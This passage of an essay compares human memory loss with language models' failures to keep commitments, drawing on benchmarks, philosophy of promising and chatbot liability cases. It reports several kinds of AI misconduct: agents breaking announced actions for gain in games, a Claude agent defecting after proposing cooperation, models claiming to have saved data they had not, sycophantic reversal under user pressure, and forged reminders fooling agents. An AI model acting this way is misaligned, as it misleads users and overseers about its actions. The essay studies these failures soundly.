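The researchers wrote 1,440 episodes, varying the task, who tried to cancel it and how, the length of the wait, and whether the assistant's instructions included a policy on cancellations. They used a quarter of the episodes to adjust their prompts and reported results for six models on the other 1,080.

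Some models dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Without a policy, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 64% of runs, gpt-6-luna in 36% and Qwen3.8-27B in 31%. The test caused some of these failures, because one task asked the assistant to post an announcement but didn't supply the text. Several models sensibly asked for it and never posted anything. gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17% of uncancelled promises overall but none when this task was excluded, while Llama still dropped 57%.

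Llama dropped slightly more of its uncancelled promises after the long wait than after the short one (67% versus 61%), but gpt-6-luna dropped fewer (28% versus 44%). If the promises had simply faded with time, both models should have dropped more after the longer wait.

The opposite error, carrying out a cancelled request, looks even more like amnesia. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out Alice's request in 69% of runs after she had explicitly cancelled it. In one transcript, it tells her, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." A few turns later, when the agenda becomes final, it makes the booking.

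A person who did this would probably have forgotten the conversation. But the model still had the text of the channel, including Alice's cancellation and its own acknowledgement. Wei and colleagues also ran two of the small models with "thinking" switched on, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it acts. The share of promises that the models carried out after Alice or her chosen delegate had cancelled them fell from 67% to 33% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% for Gemma-4-12B. Thinking added no new information about the promise, so the models must have been failing to use text they already had.

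The larger models kept track of what people had said and rarely carried out a cancelled promise, but they let the wrong people cancel. As with Anna and her father, only Alice can release the assistant from its promise, unless she has named someone else to decide or company policy gives someone else that power. When there was no such policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague told it not to bother, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%.

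One paragraph of policy largely corrected this. Under the policy, only the person who made a request, or someone she had named, could cancel it, and the assistant should check with her if anyone else tried. Qwen3.8-27B handled 63% of episodes correctly with the policy, up from 35%, and gpt-6.1-sol handled 81%, up from 50%. The policy did much less to stop the small models from carrying out cancelled promises, because they had already accepted Alice's cancellation and then lost track of it.

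### A ledger kept by the agent

Wei and colleagues tested several kinds of written record that might help an agent keep track of its promises. They first supplied their own note after every message, stating the promise and the person to whom the agent owed it. This made unauthorised cancellations less common, but some models became more likely to carry out promises that Alice had cancelled, because the note still described those promises as open. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%. When the researchers added a line saying whether someone entitled to cancel had done so, Gemma's rate fell to 32%.

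A real agent wouldn't have researchers to write its notes, so the team then had five of the models keep their own ledgers. The researchers entered the original promise, and each model could add others and mark any promise as open, released, done or on hold. The model was shown its ledger after every new message. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of cancelled promises instead of 67%, and Gemma carried out 4% instead of 53%. Llama also recorded the cancellations, but it often didn't follow its entries and still carried out 24%.

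Without a policy, however, the models also recorded invalid cancellations. When someone without the right to cancel a promise tried to, the models marked it as released in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model. The ledger then made them act consistently on this mistake. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropping promises rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting the rate at which it dropped them when nobody had cancelled.

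The ledger and the policy worked best together. gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both, and 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, but their margins of error overlap, so those gains could be due to chance. An agent therefore needs information on who may change an entry as well as what the entry says. The conversations were scripted and only Alice answered the assistant's questions, so the experiment can't show how agents would perform with colleagues who argue or change their minds.

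### Failing to act on cue

In the company channel, the assistant received an automated message when the time came. Tests of prospective memory make the cue harder to notice. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to test older adults and patients. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three everyday activities to continue the day. It must also decide whether any of its delayed tasks is due.

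The agent receives each task in the day's opening agenda, in a later update or, for seven of the 81 scored tasks, on an earlier day. Some cues appear in the scene, such as the light on a parcel locker, which should prompt the agent to produce the pickup code. Other cues are hidden, so the agent has to think of checking the clock to take medicine at nine in the evening, and has to look at the right website to complete a form when it becomes available. Eleven updates cancel, reschedule or otherwise change tasks.

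At every step the agent sees a menu of possible actions, in which tasks that are due are mixed with tasks for later and with decoys. It can choose several or none. Liu and Gabriel score the choices over the whole week with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct actions, FP the number of actions chosen when they weren't due, and FN the number of due actions missed. If three tasks are due and the agent chooses two of them and nothing else, its score for that step would be 4 / (4 + 0 + 1), or 80%. If it chooses one of them along with a decoy, its score would be 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. An agent that chooses everything to be safe therefore does badly, as does one that never acts.

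Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, each in eight configurations. Working alone with no special help, the models averaged 60.0%. They did best, averaging 65.1%, when they could switch on a regular reminder to check hidden sources. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but the detailed results put that model at 79.1%.) When the reminder was forced on every half hour, the models noticed more hidden cues but took so many unnecessary actions that their average fell to 57.8%. The best configuration caught only half of the tasks planted on an earlier day, and every configuration caught less than half of the tasks that had changed.

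A to-do ledger raised the average only to 62.8%. It made models more careful, cutting unnecessary actions from 199 to 134 in total across all eight, but they completed fewer of the tasks from earlier days (37.5%, down from 44.6%). The ledger's design may be to blame, since it could hold only five items and models had to identify each task by a menu label that changed every day. Every configuration faced the same simulated week, so small differences between them may not hold in another.

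PM-Bench is easier than real life in one way, because its menu names each task. An agent that has forgotten about the form will see "Finish the intake form" and only has to work out whether the time is right. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) pairs PM-Bench with a test in which the agent follows someone's writing or programming and has to decide for itself whether and how to help.

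### Knowing a fact without using it

A model that misses a cue may have lost the information, or it may have the information and not use it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. In a typical scenario, a user mentions in passing that his cello is in the trunk of the car. Much later, after talking about other things, he writes, "I've arrived." A helpful assistant would remind him about the cello, and another language model judges whether the reply does so.

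Using the same conversation, the researchers also asked directly where the cello was. GPT-4o answered such questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even when the conversation ran to 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it gave a useful reminder over 90% of the time when the conversation contained little besides the remark and the cue, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. So the model could find the remark in a long conversation, but the cue often didn't lead the model to use it.

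This failure resembles a clinical disorder of memory more closely than the others in these experiments do. Many of the Korsakoff patients in the apple test also knew their instruction when asked but didn't act on it.

But the user with the cello never asked for a reminder, and the model never promised one. GPT-4o may have treated the cello as outside its task. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request to be warned, GPT-4.1's success in scenarios like this one rose from 57.4% to 100%, and from 31.5% to 80.6% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. Much of the original failure therefore came from not taking on the task. The rest is closer to a failure of prospective memory, because the model still missed about a fifth of the cues at that length even with an explicit request.

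Models, like people, are less likely to respond to a cue when they are also given another task. When the user's final message also contained an unrelated request, GPT-4o's success rate across all the scenarios fell from 62.9% to 22.3%. In another experiment, a version of Qwen3 designed for long reasoning solved a competition mathematics problem between the remark and the cue. It gave the needed reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but about 40% after problems that took around 50,000.

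Stronger models miss fewer needed reminders but often give unnecessary ones. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 gave 98.2% of the needed reminders in conversations of ordinary length. Some scenarios included a control version in which the problem had already gone away, for example because the user had restored a security setting. GPT-5.2 handled only 43.9% of these control versions correctly. A model that reminds people of everything would also give the needed reminders, so a high score on those is weak evidence that a model has kept track of what still needs doing. TriggerBench's published results don't cover the more capable models OpenAI has released since.

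External memory didn't reliably help either. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall with the whole conversation in its context, but 51.6% with retrieval-augmented generation. A similarity search based on "I've arrived" is likely to miss a remark about a cello, because the two have almost nothing in common. A system that always kept important facts in its context scored 62.3%, slightly higher than with the whole conversation. For a person with amnesia, the equivalent would be a note on the front door, which he would see on his way out without having to look it up.

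### Breaking a promise for gain

A model can also fail to do what it has announced when there is no delay and no cue to miss. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models play six standard single-round games from game theory. Each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. In a game of this kind, two companies might both do well by keeping prices high, but either could do better by announcing a high price and then undercutting the other.

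The models departed from their announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios. This figure covers more than the self-interested promise-breaking named in the paper's subtitle. Shi and colleagues sorted departures by their effects, and their categories include departures that benefit everyone and departures that help the group but leave the model worse off. Models with similar overall rates differed widely in which kinds they chose. The harm done by broken announcements therefore depends on which model breaks them as well as how often.

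Most of the models broke promises without saying anything that showed they were aware of it. They may have lost track of what they had announced, like the agent that booked Maple, but a model can use information without mentioning it, so its silence isn't good evidence that it forgot. Researchers could test this by asking the model, just before it chooses, what it had announced, as Zhang and colleagues asked about the cello. If it answered correctly and then did something else, a better memory wouldn't have made it keep its promise.

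## Which features of the human cases carry over to language models?

Memory loss can explain only some of what goes wrong with language models' commitments. The human cases are still useful because people with amnesia or dementia do several things that models also do. They decide within a few minutes, repeatedly arrive at the same view, depend on notes, overrate themselves, rely on other people's memories, and sometimes leave others to settle their debts. Some of these behaviors closely resemble what happens in a model, while others do so only roughly.

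### Deciding within a short span

K.C. could weigh $100 now against $2,000 later once an experimenter had told him the amounts. English law lets a patient decide about treatment even if he will have forgotten the facts by evening, because the patient only has to retain the information long enough to use it. A language model's context window holds information for long enough in the same way. If a user pastes in two phone contracts and mentions that she travels abroad every month, the model can compare them with her travel in mind and recommend one. The recommendation is just as good even though the model will remember none of it tomorrow.

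*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) sets a higher standard. A system passes only if it remains recognisably the same conversational partner over time, which requires lasting memory, stable goals, corrections that persist, a steady voice and a steady role. Natangelo calls this continuity the minimal prerequisite for reliable agency. K.C. would fail the test because he could not carry new facts from one meeting to the next unless someone repeated them, yet he could make choices. The test may show whether people can depend on a system for months, but a system that fails it might still settle a question someone asks it now.

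The ability to hold information carries over well to language models. A context window is even better than human working memory in one way, because the text in it doesn't fade. But the law also requires a patient to understand and weigh the information, which takes more than a brief memory. A model may hold the text of a phone contract without understanding it.

### Commitments remade and commitments kept

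Ruth asks every morning for someone to feed the birds, without remembering that she asked yesterday. Her character and what she knows about herself produce the same commitment again. A model's weights have the same role. A model trained to refuse to forge prescriptions will usually refuse in each new conversation and give similar reasons, though it has no record of having refused before.

Ruth *remakes* her commitment each morning, whereas Anna's father *keeps* his when he rings at six because of what he said at noon. One way to tell these apart is to imagine that each had said nothing earlier. Ruth would still ask on Tuesday without having spoken on Monday, because she would still care about the birds and they would still be hungry, but Anna's father would have no promise to keep.

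A general value can therefore survive without any record, but a particular promise can't. Anna's father may have respected promises all his life, and may still respect them after losing his memory. He can conclude from this at any time that people ought to keep their word, but not that he gave his word to Anna or what he promised her. Likewise, training can give a model a strong tendency to keep its commitments, but it can't give the model the commitment to book the Maple room for Alice, because training ended before Alice asked.

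The match is good, except that a model's weights respond to everything in the context, including pressure from the user. Natangelo illustrates this with an invented conversation in which a model states that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. Three turns later the user disagrees, and the model replies, "You may be right". The model is then more like Harold, who gives each of his children a different answer, than like Ruth. People with different opinions could test how steady a model's view is by asking it the same question. A developer who replaces the model also replaces its tendencies, so the next version may make different commitments.

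### What a record has to contain

The feature that carries over best is the means of keeping a particular promise. A patient needs a note and a general policy of following his notes. An AI agent can have an entry in external memory as its note and a trained tendency to act on the text in its context as its policy.

Tang and colleagues use a notation from earlier research on software agents that spells out what such an entry must contain:

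c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Here x owes y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the period δ, unless ρ releases x. In the meeting-room example, the assistant (x) owes Alice (y) a booking of Maple (α) once the agenda is final (φ), in time for Friday (δ), unless Alice cancels (ρ). The note by the telephone needs nearly the same entries, but it also needs to record why he made the promise and whether he has already kept it, which the notation leaves out. If Alice's meeting moves online, an agent that doesn't know why she wants the room can't tell that the booking has become pointless.

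An entry is useful only if the agent writes it and the software retrieves it at the right time. Tang and colleagues gave small models a memory tool, and in 10.4% of replies the models claimed to have saved a preference they hadn't saved. A patient does the same when he tells his daughter he has written something down and hasn't. In Natangelo's example of failed retrieval, a user mentions a food allergy in one conversation and asks for a meal plan several conversations later, but the software doesn't retrieve the stored allergy.

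### Reciting a commitment without acting on it

Suppose an assistant has two standing commitments to a user, to leave shellfish out of her meals and to spend no more than £60 a week. Before each step, software rebuilds the context and copies in whichever notes best match the task.

| Step | What the assistant does | Shellfish note in context? | Budget note in context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers "What have you agreed to leave out?" | Yes | No |
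| 2 | Answers "How much may you spend?" | No | Yes |
| 3 | Orders food for the week | No | Yes |

Anyone who tested the assistant by asking about each commitment would give it full marks, but it might still order prawns.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe this failure formally. They call a commitment active at a step only if it is present in a way that can affect what the model produces next. A note that stays in the store is not active. They then look at a stretch of several steps and ask whether each commitment was active at some step, and whether all of them were active at the *same* step. If ◇p means that p is true at one or more steps in the stretch, then

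◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

In the table, p means "the shellfish note is active" and q means "the budget note is active". Each is true at some step, but never at the same step.

Perrier and Bennett measure this with two scores. Weak persistence is the share of stretches in which every commitment is active at least once, and strong persistence is the share in which all of them are active at the same step. If one commitment is active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered ones, then over stretches of two or more steps weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. Older AI programs that kept their goals and beliefs in permanent stores avoided this problem because they consulted the stores together whenever they acted.

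This explains how an agent can recite every commitment correctly and still break one, but Perrier and Bennett report no experiments. Even their stricter score has a gap, since the commitments can all be present at one step in a stretch while the agent acts at another. Having everything present isn't enough either, since the small model that acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room had the whole exchange in its context. Perrier and Bennett accept that a model can in effect ignore information in its context, but their scores don't explain why.

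Other experiments confirm that statements of commitment are a poor guide to which agents will act on them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents stated their commitment to complying with a policy before each scenario began, and a judge scored how firm it was. Every run scored at least 4 out of 5, but the agents still failed to comply under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Since the agents had all sounded equally committed, the scores did not predict which would fail. Asking them what the policy required in that scenario might have predicted compliance better, though the researchers did not test this.

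*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which agents exchange messages and then choose whether to cooperate. In one, a Claude agent proposed that both players choose the cooperative option, then defected while the other cooperated. In another, a Claude agent described the outcome in which both players defect as cooperation. An agent that has mixed up the options could act as it said it would and still let its partner down. These exchanges were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

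The Korsakoff patients in the apple test behaved in much the same way, but the cause may differ. A model can fail because the software never gave it the note.

### Promising too much

A model that makes empty commitments is wrong about its own abilities, much like a patient who doesn't know he forgets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent named Ash that said it would "reply silently via email only" while posting related material in a public chat channel. Ash was wrong about what it was doing then, which suggests the problem is broader than misjudging the future. The researchers think such agents lack an adequate model of themselves.

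In both cases, the listener thinks the speaker has taken care of something, so she makes no other arrangement. But the patient's picture of himself used to be accurate, whereas the model's picture of itself may never have been. Tang and colleagues note that developers tell a model which tools it has but almost never whether it will run again. Models may also get this wrong because they learn to write from text by people, who can usually remind each other of things the next day.

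Unawareness of memory loss is easier to correct in a model than in a patient. A patient may reject the news that his memory is bad, and will forget it even if he accepts it. Small models without tools became much more honest when given a paragraph about their limits, and a developer can insert the same paragraph into every conversation.

### Other people as the memory

Anna can ring her father at half past six to remind him what he promised, and a user can remind a model by pasting yesterday's conversation into a new one. The model may then continue as though it had never stopped. Like Anna's father, it has only the other person's word for what happened. *Agents of Chaos* reports that its agents dealt with their owners, strangers and other agents, and had no reliable way to tell them apart beyond their instructions and the conversation. A forged reminder can therefore fool a model, as the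 nephew's note might fool the patient.

A reminder is also useful only if the one who receives it can still act on it. Anna's father can pick up the telephone, but a shop's chatbot may have no way to give a refund, even if the customer proves that it offered one. In that case, the customer takes the record of the offer to the shop.

### When someone else has to answer

Ruth's son can pay her roofer under a lasting power of attorney, whether or not she remembers ordering the roof. Companies have faced similar demands to honor statements written by their chatbots. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

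In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there said that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's own policy page, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation in February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the policy page.

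Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Customers had no reason to know that one page was accurate and another was not. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

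Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given Moffatt false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He did not decide that the airline had made a promise. Damages for negligent misrepresentation are supposed to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement. But Rivers calculated them as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, so Moffatt received roughly the refund the chatbot had described.

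The result might be less favorable for someone who had not yet spent anything. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the price was too high. An owner who has lost only a good deal would have to argue that the offer itself was binding. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a chatbot's lack of authority may determine whether it changed a contract, but not whether it misled someone or whether the company must investigate.

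*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. In a 2024 message to a legal mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha think South African courts might reason the same way, but they found no reported South African case on the point.

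A Chinese court has since ruled on an AI app's statement that was much closer to a promise. In June 2025, a user asked the general-purpose app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, according to City News Service, it replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan", and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that the court found that an AI system has no legal status, so it can't make a binding declaration of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The lawyer Ivy Liang adds that neither side appealed. She explains that Chinese courts consider whether the provider was at fault, for example by failing to warn users, and do not impose liability for a wrong answer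 alone.

Both decisions deny that the chatbot is a legal person, but the Canadian one held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said, while the Chinese one held that the chatbot's promise bound nobody. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a customer, who would naturally assume it spoke for the airline. When a general-purpose app offers money if it is wrong about a campus, the offer is much less likely to reflect its developer's policy.

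Legislators can also impose a duty regardless of what the chatbot says. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. If a chatbot promises that a colleague will call back, a rule like this obliges the business to find someone to make the call.

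The comparison with an attorney is only partly right. Ruth's son acts for Ruth, who made the commitment, and pays with her money, whereas a chatbot speaks for the company, which pays with its own. A closer human case would be a hotel that let a man with severe amnesia take reservations at its front desk without a booking register. If a family he had booked in arrived to find no room, the hotel could hardly use his forgetting as an excuse.

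### Whether anyone owes what the chatbot promised

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that holding companies liable doesn't fully solve the problem of responsibility gaps. Such a gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a suitable target. Löhr traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Matthias on machines that learn. Löhr thinks that promises create a special kind of gap, because a promisor owes it to a particular person to do what was promised.

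Many philosophers would treat the chatbot as a proxy through which its owner or designer makes the promise. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant, Alexa, Amazon owes them the chocolate. But he also imagines a future Alexa that spends a year adapting to its user. This Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as the product comes out, but doesn't. Amazon inspects the device and finds no defect, since it had warned the buyer that Alexa would make mistakes while learning. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor the engineers, who could not predict or control what Alexa said, owe the user what it promised. People must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or admit that chatbots don't really make promises and that no existing words describe what they do.

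The argument relies heavily on a lack of control. Löhr supposes that chat apps already adjust their networks to each user, but ordinary use generally leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters only stored text, which a company can inspect. Companies can also prevent many broken promises because, as Tang and colleagues point out, they can check an assistant for empty commitments before customers use it. A company that sells an assistant knowing it offers reminders it can't send resembles the man who knew he would forget and didn't set an alarm.

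Companies can also answer for particular statements their chatbots make. In April 2025, a support bot at the software company Cursor told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a co-founder then wrote publicly that the company had no such policy and that the bot had been wrong.

Löhr's case is stronger for small promises that cost nobody any money. If Alexa says, "I promise to be more careful about the time", and then makes the same mistake, no court will hear the complaint and nobody at Amazon made the promise. But the human cases make his second option less alarming than he suggests. When a woman with advanced dementia says "I promise" to every request out of politeness, her family can say that she used the words of a promise without making one. That description may also fit some of what chatbots produce.

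Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, rejects the assumption that a promise or an offer requires a speaker with the right intention. He proposes that whether words count as a promise or an offer depends on how they change the "conversational score", the running record of what the people in a conversation may take for granted. An emailed job offer could then be real even if a model wrote it, and applicants could go on treating such emails as they do now, without having to find out who or what wrote them. The proposal would not settle who has to honour the offer. If the employer replies that nobody authorised the email, the applicant faces the question that the Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court answered differently.

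## Where does the comparison with human memory loss fail?

Cousens proposes that an email can be a real offer whatever went on inside the program that wrote it. Most accounts of promising give more weight to the speaker's state of mind. Anna's father promises at noon to ring her and has forgotten by half past twelve, but nobody doubts that when he promised, he meant to ring and knew she would wait for the call. If a language model has no such states of mind, the comparison fails because the model never made a commitment it could forget.

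### Tiehen's argument that models cannot promise

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't promise because they don't understand causes. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes learning from observation from learning what happens when someone intervenes. In church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836, rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had prayed for it within the past month than on days when it had not. The economists who found this pattern think drought explains it. People pray during droughts, and in Murcia the weather that makes a drought also tends to bring rain later. In symbols,

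P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where do(prayer) means that someone makes the church pray whatever the weather. The records fit both explanations equally well. Pearl concludes that a system can't learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some assumptions about causes, and Tiehen thinks language models start with none.

He then applies this to theory of mind, which K.C. kept after his accident. On the leading account, theory of mind is a theory about causes, such as how beliefs and desires together produce actions. A system with no grasp of causes would therefore have no concept of a belief. But on the analysis of speech that Tiehen favours, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to make a listener believe it, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. Tiehen thinks all speech acts, including promises, need intentions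 of this kind. He doesn't deny that models may have other intentions, but he claims that a model could produce "I'll ring you at six" at the right moment without any idea that Anna has a mind and will be waiting.

Models do well on tests of theory of mind, however. In one test, Alice saves a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answers that Alice will look where she left it. Tiehen replies that people have to infer each other's beliefs, whereas a model can learn from its training text which words go with "believe" and "want" without inferring anything hidden. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, by Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, supports him with a test designed to detect a causal model of minds, though GPT-4o is now an old model. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement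 to unclear definitions, since some researchers count a model as having theory of mind if its answers match people's.

Tiehen's premise about causes, which he admits is controversial, is the weakest part of the argument. Training text states causes outright as well as recording correlations, and the economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia is one example. Tiehen could answer that such statements don't help a reader who has no idea what "cause" means. A harder objection for him is that developers train a model further after text prediction, using people's rankings of its replies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from a model's first training goal, which was prediction, that it can only predict words. A model that produces a reply and then changes according to how people rank it is in some ways more like someone who intervenes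 than someone who reads old records.

Tiehen also argues that a model with theory of mind should use it constantly to get what it wants, by lying, threatening or pleading, and he sees little sign of this. In more than half of the scenarios in the 2026 game experiments, however, models did not take the actions they had announced. If they did this to mislead their partners, it is the sort of evidence Tiehen asks for, but they may only have lost track of what they had announced.

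If Tiehen is right, a model's "I'll remind you at nine" is not a promise, though a user can still understand it and be misled by it. He grants that a model's words have their usual meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), because they think literal meaning also requires intentions that models can't plausibly have. Tiehen makes an exception for theories on which a speech act only has to express the speaker's state of mind. Liberman's theory, on which a promise expresses a resolution, seems to be one of these, but she also requires the promisor to recognise that he is making a promise. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without the idea of another mind.

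### Promising if models have intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models do represent the world, though they conclude less than their title might suggest. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of Othello moves. A separate program could then work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another study, models trained on the output of a hidden process developed internal states that matched its structure. If text is the output of people with beliefs, a model might come to represent those beliefs in the same way. This challenges but doesn't refute Tiehen's view that models learn only how words for mental states go together, because a model could represent a process without knowing what would happen if someone interfered with it.

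Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because these also require stable tendencies to act. Agents that write software provide some of the best evidence for intentions, because they make a plan, follow it over many steps and revise it when a test fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and a slight change of wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that such failures don't settle the matter, and explores a modest view that allows people to attribute some mental states to models under certain conditions.

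Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to the problem of instability, with different consequences for promises. The first is that each session with a model may be a separate agent, with its own beliefs and goals. An agent that writes "I'll check the figures tomorrow" might then be promising sincerely, but it would no longer exist the next day. If software passed its note to a new session, a different agent would do the checking. A strict reading of Locke had the same implication for K.C., and his relatives and doctors had good reason to reject it.

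Alternatively, a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe to achieve that goal. The same promisor would then persist from one day to the next, but it might say "I'll check" only because users like to hear it. An insincere promise can still bind the person who makes it, but the user would be wise to find out whether the agent has scheduled the check rather than rely on its word.

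### An ability lost and an ability never had

K.C. had thirty years of ordinary memory before his accident, so he had presumably waited for people who were late, kept some promises and broken others. A model's training data may contain many descriptions of such episodes, but they happened to other people. A patient's past also gives his family something to preserve. Anna can help her father remain a man who rings when he says he will, and Ruth's son can consult the statement she signed before her illness. A model has no earlier self with a better memory whose wishes anyone could consult.

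People with developmental amnesia, such as Jon and H.C., never had normal episodic memory, yet H.C. weighed present against future rewards as healthy people did. So a person can care about the future without ever having had a normal memory, and never having had one can't by itself disqualify a language model.

Jon and H.C. lack much of one kind of memory, but they have learned a great deal from their own lives. If Jon broke a promise to a friend as a boy, he might have forgotten the occasion, but he could still have learned that this friend minds broken promises. A model without external memory can't learn anything about a particular friend that lasts beyond the conversation. Developmental amnesia therefore makes the missing past less important to the comparison, but it also shows that Jon and H.C. can keep what they learn about people, which such a model can't.

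### One body and many conversations

Whatever Anna's father forgets, he will still be the man who promised to ring her, so she knows who owes her the call. It is harder to say who owes what a chatbot promised, because a model may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once, and those conversations have no access to one another. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss which of the things associated with a model, if any, is a mind. Their main candidates would also be candidates for the one who owes what the chatbot promised.

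| Candidate | What it is | What would follow for a promise made in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights and design, wherever they run | Every conversation owes it, even one that has promised the opposite |
| The physical instance | The hardware running the model | The one who owes it may change when another data centre takes over |
| The virtual instance | The model as it takes part in one conversation | It has the same promisor for as long as that model continues the conversation |
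| The thread | The conversation, even if another model takes over | It survives a change of model, but a new conversation doesn't inherit it |

The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance and two views based on a model's persona, the character it adopts. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates in the table. He thinks the separate steps by which a model produces text share only the transcript and similar weights, which is too little for them to belong to one lasting mind.

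Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks how much passes from one token to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores information that later steps can draw on. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, this happens in 80 layers, each with 8 separate channels. By the 101st token, the model can draw on 100 earlier positions, which gives

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

connections, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. This is a good answer to the complaint that a conversation is only a string of disconnected steps. It is less impressive as a rival to the transcript, because software could discard all these numbers and recalculate them from the transcript and the same weights. Nor does any of it reach other conversations unless software carries it there.

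*This Is So Claude!* (2026) questions whether people need to settle matters of identity before they talk about a model's character. A user who says "this sounds like Claude" is not claiming to have found the same individual again. That seems right about character, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which agent owes her a room booking.

The human body also carries feelings, which can outlast memories. Amnesic patients stayed sad after they had forgotten the film that upset them. But when a user complains to a model on Monday, no unease carries over into Tuesday's conversation.

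An agent with its own external memory is more like a single person. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), researchers wrote a description of an agent's identity into a private file and then held 32 conversations with the agent. Each conversation started afresh but used the same file, so a permitted change in one affected the next. Such an agent could record that Alice was annoyed on Monday and treat her more carefully on Tuesday, though its note would be a fact about her, not a mood of its own. Unlike a body, a file is easy to copy. If someone duplicates an agent that has promised to book Alice a room, both copies may book one.

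### Slow learning and sudden replacement

K.C. gradually learned what his new personality was like, and people who used a pager for seven weeks kept some of the benefit after they gave it back. If Anna complained every evening for a year, her father might come to set an alarm without knowing why. Complaints don't change a deployed model's weights. A thousand users could tell it that its reminders never arrive, and it would still promise the next user a reminder unless a developer retrained it or changed its instructions or tools.

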